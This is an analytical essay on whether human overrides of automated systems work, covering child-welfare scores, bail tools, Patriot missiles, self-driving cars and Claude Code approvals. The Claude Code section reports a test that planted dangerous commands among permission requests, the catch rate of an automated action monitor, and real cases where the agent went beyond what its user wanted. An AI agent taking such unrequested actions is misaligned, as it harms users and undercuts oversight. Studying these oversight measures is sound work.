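Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Those figures show little sign of automation bias. The usual worry is instead that doctors dismiss so many irrelevant warnings that they also dismiss important ones.

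The doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert appears, so to override it she only has to stick to her decision. But the Polish caseworker sees a recommendation before choosing, and has to come up with an alternative to override it.

A 90 per cent override rate could reflect good or bad decisions. If 95 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who dismisses 90 and acts on 10 may have acted on all five that matter, or she may have dismissed those five and changed 10 safe prescriptions.

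American judges have also often departed from software's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. According to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, simulations had suggested that these tools would sharply reduce the number of people in jail, but the reductions rarely happened, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the advice.

A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk and required judges who wanted bail to give a reason. Albright (2019) found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the change because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Overriding these ratings meant treating defendants more harshly than the default, so white defendants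 benefited more often from lenient recommendations.

The evidence from Kentucky supports Green's doubts about judicial discretion as a safeguard. A state could correctly cite a high override rate as proof that its judges think for themselves, even though their overrides harmed Black defendants.

The effect was different in Maryland, where Bushway and colleagues (2012), also cited in the article, studied sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. Judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Defendants benefited from both tendencies. A reviewer who consistently prefers leniency can correct overly harsh recommendations quite well but almost never correct overly lenient ones.

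### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The best field evidence that people can correct a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to estimate two risks for each child: that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and that someone will report the family again. The worker sees the highest of these estimates as a score from 1 to 20.

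If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory investigation," but the worker can still close the call with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were returning zeros for parts of a family's history, which made some of the displayed scores wrong, though usually only slightly. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers saw and did. They published the results as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* in 2020 and reanalysed the data in 2022. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those. The reanalysis covers 12,680 reports from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, up to December 2017.

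The workers did pay attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 77 per cent of the cases that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 65 per cent of equivalent cases before. The share of other cases they investigated fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

Workers also corrected many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The results suggest that they were right to do so, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range. When a case deserved a mandatory flag, workers were about as likely to investigate it whether or not the flag appeared, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12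 points too low.

The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Workers declined to investigate 34 per cent of all calls with a mandatory flag and 43 per cent of those flagged by mistake, although overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval. The difference is in the right direction, but the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports only 41 wrongly flagged cases. If the group was about that size in 2020, the nine-point difference amounts to roughly four families.

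The 2022 analysis also compared wrongly flagged families with similar unflagged ones, and found signs that the flag had made workers more likely to investigate. The wrongly flagged families were investigated more often, and their investigations were less likely to lead to services, though neither result met the study's strict standard for statistical significance. Workers resisted wrong flags more often than right ones, but they may still have investigated some families only because of a wrong flag.

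The more encouraging result is harder to interpret because the fault did not affect cases at random. Families with a long history in the records had more data that the faulty queries could turn into zeros, so the underestimated cases may have been more serious to begin with. The 2022 analysis adjusted for the true score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. Underestimated cases still had about 70 per cent higher odds of investigation than correctly scored ones, and once investigated they were also more likely to lead to services. The workers were evidently detecting real danger, though this doesn't prove that they noticed anything wrong with the score.

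Staff may have listened to the call and read the records, as they did before the tool existed. The result for the child is the same whatever the reason for their decisions, but the reason matters to a regulator because that habit could disappear as the office hires people who have only ever worked with the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers could hear the caller's account and open the original records, where the correct information was still available. They had time to look, and many had learned to make these decisions without software. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. With a list of inputs, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

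Overrides in Allegheny also had a different racial effect from those in Kentucky. After the launch, workers investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of the others, a gap of nine points, the same as before. If the county had instead investigated the same number of reports, choosing those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent, a gap of 15 points. The researchers found no sign that workers followed the score more for one group than for the other, and the smaller gap came from the other information workers used. A smaller gap does not by itself make the workers' decisions more accurate. Outcomes are known only for families that the county investigated, so if a worker closed a call about a child in danger, the researchers could not count it as an error.

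### Approving the actions of AI agents

Coding agents produce far more approval decisions than a hotline or a prison. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent by August, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

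Anthropic considers an approval rate that high a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone is poor evidence for this, because most requests are for harmless, routine commands that users should approve. Comparing it with the rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Plans are easier to judge than lines of code, come up less often and determine the work that follows. But a user who rejects a plan may just want something different, so the 39 per cent can't be read as a count of errors caught.

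The 97 per cent also covers only the requests that people still see. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. If people mostly switch off requests that they would have approved anyway, the remaining requests should be more doubtful than average, which makes the 97 per cent approval rate look worse.

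People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an Anthropic study of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so over 40 per cent of the time, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Over the same range of experience, interruptions by users rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns.

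These users were moving from approval to supervision, which gave them more reason to interrupt. An inspector would conclude that experienced users had stopped checking or that they had become more careful, depending on whether the inspector looked only at approvals or only at interruptions. Neither number measures whether they catch more mistakes. Experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

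Anthropic partly supplied the missing number. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test project, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. In Yan's experiment, people blocked about 60 per cent of unrequested actions, but such actions were common there. Anthropic's test was closer to normal use because each tester had to find one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

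Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent). Humans caught only six of the 116 it missed, so in this test a person reviewing every command after the automatic check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

That comparison calls for caution. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, the commands were obviously dangerous, and Anthropic was making the case for a product change. An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, usually because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged then that replacing a careful human reviewer with the check was arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

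Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work, so the approval mode may not have caused the difference.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Claude Code now returns to manual approval only after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, though the agent may also ask the user about a blocked action. An approval rate from late 2026 will therefore cover fewer and more doubtful requests than the 97 per cent figure did, so a fall to 80 per cent would not necessarily mean that users had become more careful.

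### Why the rates differ so much

The table sets out the main figures with the arrangement behind each.

| Decision and records | Default | Cost of disagreeing | Override rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles in Polish job centres, 2014–2019 | The recommended profile | A justification | Under 4% | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska |
| Risk levels in Catalan prisons, official's estimate | The calculated level | Not stated | 5% or less | AlgorithmWatch |
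| Mandatory flags in Allegheny County, 2016–2017 | Investigation | A supervisor's approval | 34% | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |
| Hospital drug alerts, review of studies | The doctor's own order, once she dismisses the alert | Usually a click or a short reason | 49–96% | Van der Sijs and colleagues |
| Claude Code permission requests, 2026 | The agent waits | An interrupted task | 3% | Anthropic |
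| Claude Code plans, 2026 | The agent waits | A wait for a new plan | 39% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code turns, experienced users | The agent continues | Having to watch and step in | About 9% | jc-aiwiki |

The effort required to override a system explains less about how often people do it than one might expect. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag and did so a third of the time, while Polish caseworkers only had to give a justification and hardly ever overrode their system. The effort probably matters more when people have no strong view of their own. A hotline worker who has just heard a caller describe a well-fed child in a clean house can give the supervisor specific reasons, whereas a caseworker who disagrees with a points total that nobody will explain to her has much less to put in a justification.

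The type of task does not explain the pattern either. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found that people trust systems too much on tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and too little on predictions of human behaviour. If this explained the override rates, prison staff would often reject a forecast of reoffending and doctors would usually accept a warning about an allergy, but the field rates show the opposite.

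A better explanation is whether people have formed a view from their own evidence before they see the output. The doctor has already chosen a drug, and the hotline worker has heard the call. The developer knows what she asked for, so she can judge a plan, but she may have no opinion on one of dozens of shell commands. RisCanvi is a less clear case because Catalan staff interview the prisoners themselves. But they do so by filling in the program's own list of risk factors, which leaves them little basis for disagreeing with its result.

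The employer also affects how often people override a system. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish program, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their surroundings. It identifies four influences on whether caseworkers oversee a system: policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology. Poland's job centres were short of staff and training places, so caseworkers had little reason to move someone into a better profile when they might have had nothing to offer them.

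Some agreement is also coincidence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A caseworker who ignores a mid-range score but happens to make the decision it suggested is recorded as having followed it. A court that relied on agreement rates, as the CJEU did with credit scores, could therefore conclude that the score determined decisions it did not influence.

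## Investigations of cases where an override existed

Unlike an override rate, an accident investigation can often show what the person saw and how many seconds they had, and sometimes why they acted as they did.

### Patriot missiles and two allied aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes an operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for over 35 years.

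During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet appeared to be heading straight for the battery, and it did not reply to the battery's identification signal. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

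The Patriot crew could have waited, and the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and trust the system. This crew also had little other evidence, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, it had not received one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the pilots didn't know about. The inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which were far broader than the threat from Iraq required.

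US Central Command blamed the transponder. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, and that nobody was disciplined. The override therefore failed even though the crew obeyed their rules.

The training made more sense for a heavy missile attack than for this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period when allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms. Nearly half of all alarms would then have been false, so a crew would have had good reason to doubt any of them.

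After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Commanders had in effect added an approval step, but the officer gave approval without knowing or remembering that his order would allow a launcher to fire.

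An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), however, reported that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two batteries. Another news story, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, reported that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain how, so it is hard to know how far these reports conflict with Hawley's account.

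Both incidents followed years of narrow training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills for tracking other aircraft. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says nobody had clearly defined it, and officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement.

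The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented a third mistake of this kind, but an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask another headquarters for permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added similar incidents to its training, but Hawley reports that crews still made such errors in operational tests when events departed from the script.

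### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. She could take control instantly by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

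| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with Herzberg now in the next lane | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could see Herzberg |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop it in time | Still looking down |
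| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

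The software gave the operator no useful help. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. An alert at the start of that second would have been better, but still too late, because the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop. To prevent the collision, the operator had to notice the danger before the software detected it.

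Uber had removed other safeguards. Its system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which left it relying on one person to replace both the automatic braking and a colleague.

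The operator of the Uber car was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*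 (2023). Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

Vasquez had more control than the people in most of Elish's "moral crumple zone" cases, because watching the road would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. But Uber could foresee that some operators would stop watching, and it could have identified them from recordings it had.

### Tesla drivers who had time to brake

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it continuously. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

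Lack of time to react explains few of the crashes. In 109 crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

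These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks that they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that could do so much of the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust it too much. The design also discouraged small corrections, because Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then stopped steering. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed.

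That design also contributed to 111 crashes in which drivers seem to have overridden the steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Drivers can also override the car's speed by mistake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that a driver who crashed into a Texas family's home, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. Treating every logged override as a correction would classify these cases as successes.

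In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and links foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had fixed the problem, citing 20 crashes.

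Courts have had to divide the blame between driver and manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. His car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a jury nevertheless found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, says that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages.

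*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla has since settled other cases, it reports, including one over a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph. The terms of that settlement are confidential, so it does not establish who was at fault.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also needs a supervising driver. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million cars with the system on 9 October 2025, according to 力基咨询's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), after reports that they had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic. 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives the totals at that point as 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Red lights are hard to supervise because the driver can see the light from far away but expects the car to brake, and has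 little road left by the time it is clear that the car won't.

### Cigna's denials and the Lavender system

In two other reported cases, a person was supposed to approve decisions before they could cause harm. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The program sent mismatches to a doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

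Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the training to judge it. But a former Cigna doctor told reporters that he and his colleagues signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files, so they would not have seen an unusual symptom that justified a test. Cigna rejected the report as biased and incomplete. It said its PxDx program sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still receive a bill they had expected Cigna to pay. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a proposed class action over the program and let other parts proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

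The other report comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that interviewed six intelligence officers in 2024. The officers described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the people marked had little or no connection to militant groups.

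If that error rate applied to everyone, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex could reveal a mistake only if the person was a woman. A man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone would pass the check, however carefully the officer carried it out.

The Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm it was lawful. No court is known to have ruled on the officers' account, which rests largely on anonymous testimony. The Cigna figures are better supported because the reporters obtained internal company records.

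### When human judgement helped, and when it did not

Stanislav Petrov's case is probably the best-known success. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He could not launch anything, but his superiors would rely on his assessment. He had only minutes to make it because a missile would arrive in less than half an hour. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. Ground radar never detected missiles, and investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

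Petrov did not know that the warning was false, and later put the odds at about even. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. As an engineer, he knew how the satellite system worked, and he distrusted it because it was new. Much of the story comes from his later interviews, and nobody knows whether his superiors would have ordered an attack if he had confirmed the warning.

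In the Überlingen collision, the automated warning was correct. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated with each other and issued opposite instructions, a climb for the airliner and a descent for the cargo jet. But seven seconds earlier, a controller in Zurich had told the airliner to descend, and he soon repeated the instruction. The airliner's crew had about 36 seconds to resolve the contradiction. They followed the controller, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

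The controller did not know what the automated systems had recommended. Germany's air accident investigators concluded that he had noticed the danger too late and that the airliner's crew had continued to descend against the automated warning. They also found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the automated warning even if a controller says otherwise. Limiting human override can be safer when the machine has information that the people lack and there is no time to share it.

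### Recurring causes

Lack of time was decisive in some of these cases, but extra time helps only if the person is paying attention. The Patriot crew had about a minute and Petrov had a few minutes, while many Tesla drivers had five seconds or more and needed only one or two. A minimum time for human review or intervention would have stopped Cigna's 1.2-second denials but would have done little for an inattentive driver.

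The people who did pay attention often had nothing independent to check the output against. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol on a screen and a radio link through another battery. Petrov, by contrast, had ground radar and an idea of what a real attack should look like. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County also had independent information to check against.

Trust often came from the organisation as well as from habit. The Army told its crews to trust Patriot, and Tesla chose the name Autopilot. Uber's operator relied mostly on her own experience of 73 completed trips on the route, which were persuasive but provided very little evidence about rare failures.

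Too much work or too little can undermine an override. The controller at Überlingen was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his radar's collision warning and his main telephone line, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of his company, including three managers, of negligent homicide. Patriot crews had too little to do. An Army general described their work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

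People may also be penalized for disagreeing or for taking time to check. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had threatened to fire a doctor, Debby Day, for working too slowly on a different kind of review, in which nurses prepared the recommendations. She said she was finding mistakes in the nurses' work. Cigna replied that it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials and expected thorough, independent reviews. Both accounts can be true if Cigna's written policy required careful reviews but its productivity targets rewarded speed.

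### Why investigations cannot give a failure rate

Most of these investigations began because something had gone badly wrong. If a Tesla driver brakes in time, there is usually no crash for NHTSA to examine. NHTSA's finding that 82 per cent of drivers braked late or not at all therefore describes drivers who crashed, and the figure for all drivers who faced a hazard could be far lower.

Suppose drivers of one car meet 1,000 hazards that the software misses and brake in time for 990. Drivers of another car meet the same number and brake in time for 500. Investigators would examine 10 crashes of the first car and 500 of the second. In every crash of either car, they would find a driver who failed to brake in time, although drivers of the first car are far better at correcting the software's mistakes.

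To tell the two apart, a regulator needs the number of hazards, or at least the distance driven and a complete count of crashes. Even a complete count of crashes is hard to get. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device went off, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police involve an airbag. A crash rate based on such data might be low partly because Tesla never learned about some crashes.

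The choice of denominator can also greatly change how safe a system appears. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq, or 18 per cent, were attacks on friendly aircraft. As a share of the 41,000 allied sorties, two shootdowns come to about 0.005 per cent. The first figure is a better measure of how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second is a better measure of the risk to a pilot on one flight. To judge the override, one would need to know how often crews saw a false track and held fire, which neither figure measures.

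Successful overrides can enter the records as accidents. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may well have prevented a head-on collision. Petrov's case has the opposite bias because people remember it for his being right, although an officer who dismissed a real warning would have been just as independent.

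Some questions about an override can be answered from a single case, without knowing how often failures occur. The log from the Tempe crash is enough to establish that Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any operator to use, and thousands of safe trips on the same route would not change that.

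## What an override must involve to count

A regulator who gives credit only for overrides that work needs a way to identify them before an accident happens. Researchers have proposed several tests of effective human control, but these tests sometimes produce different results for the same system.

### What the person in charge needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

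- Causal power: they can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: they can decide to take that action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

An overseer has no causal power if the stop button is broken or if their office ignores reviewers' objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars through a long, uneventful shift may lose self-control, because an ordinary person's mind will wander. The fourth condition excludes a racist overseer of university admissions who deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour, even if that overseer understands the software well.

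According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. If a company's reviewer has no time or information, it is unfair to blame her for a missed error, and for the same reason the company doesn't deserve regulatory credit for employing her.

These conditions are harder to apply in advance. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts. An inspector can't see whether someone means well, and may discover that a reviewer knew too little only after the reviewer has missed something. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their most demanding standard requires the person and the system together to outperform either alone.

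### Control by people who are not at the switch

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree that being "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful human control, since a person's whole task may be to press a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which concern more than the operator.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, and would behave differently if those changed. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies failed to do this. It classified its pictures well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

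A caseworker who confirms every fraud flag will be right whenever the flag is right, so her record may look excellent even though she follows the score and not the claimant's documents. Ordinary accuracy figures can't distinguish her from a careful reviewer. To tell them apart, someone has to give her a case in which the score and the documents disagree, which is the basic argument for testing reviewers with planted errors.

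Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets this condition, because a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. A benefits office would have the same gap if its data scientists knew that the model misjudged people who had recently changed their names, but the caseworkers who signed the refusals did not.

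The two accounts disagree about software that ignores the controls and lands the aircraft after the pilot collapses. The pilot has no causal power, so Sterz and colleagues' conditions rule the pilot out as an effective overseer. The aircraft could still be under meaningful human control if its designers understood the software, accepted responsibility for it and made it respond to the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example of separate lanes that could keep automated vehicles away from cyclists they can't deal with safely. Both accounts can be right. The aircraft and the separate lanes may be very safe, and a regulator can give credit for their design, but not for an override, because neither has one.

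Meaningful control doesn't guarantee a good result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack satisfies both tracking and tracing. Their conditions identify who should answer for the attack, but don't establish that anyone would have prevented it.

### Signs of a rubber stamp

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) begins with jobs in which the person has no real override. Wagner uses "quasi-automation" for a system that is effectively automated, with a person added to approve its results. His cases are drivers of partly self-driving cars, police who search air passengers on an algorithm's advice, and Facebook's outsourced content moderators.

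Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, weak qualifications, heavy personal liability, little support or incomplete information. They must adapt to the machine, or they lack the authority to disagree with it or rarely use that authority. To show why time matters, he cites research in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. If a car gives five seconds' warning, the driver becomes formally responsible well before they can control it adequately.

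Liability is a less obvious sign. Wagner suspects that an employer who assigns heavy liability to a reviewer mainly wants someone to blame, but liability could also make a reviewer more careful if they have the time and information they need. He recommends the "just culture" in EU aviation rules, which protects staff from punishment for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

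If reviewers rarely disagree with the system, that is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping its decisions, because the system may rarely be wrong.

### A checklist of seven items

These accounts overlap enough to support a short checklist of what the person needs:

- Means: a control that rejects, changes, reverses or stops what the system does.
- Time: long enough to notice a problem, think and act before the harm occurs.
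- Information: evidence about the case that doesn't come only from the system.
- Competence: the skill to judge the output and knowledge of how the system tends to fail.
- Authority: permission to act on their own judgement.
- Freedom from penalty: no loss of pay, standing or employment for a reasonable override, or for the time spent checking.
- Reversibility: a way to undo the action, or a delay before any action that nobody can undo.

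An override also presupposes a system that complies with it.

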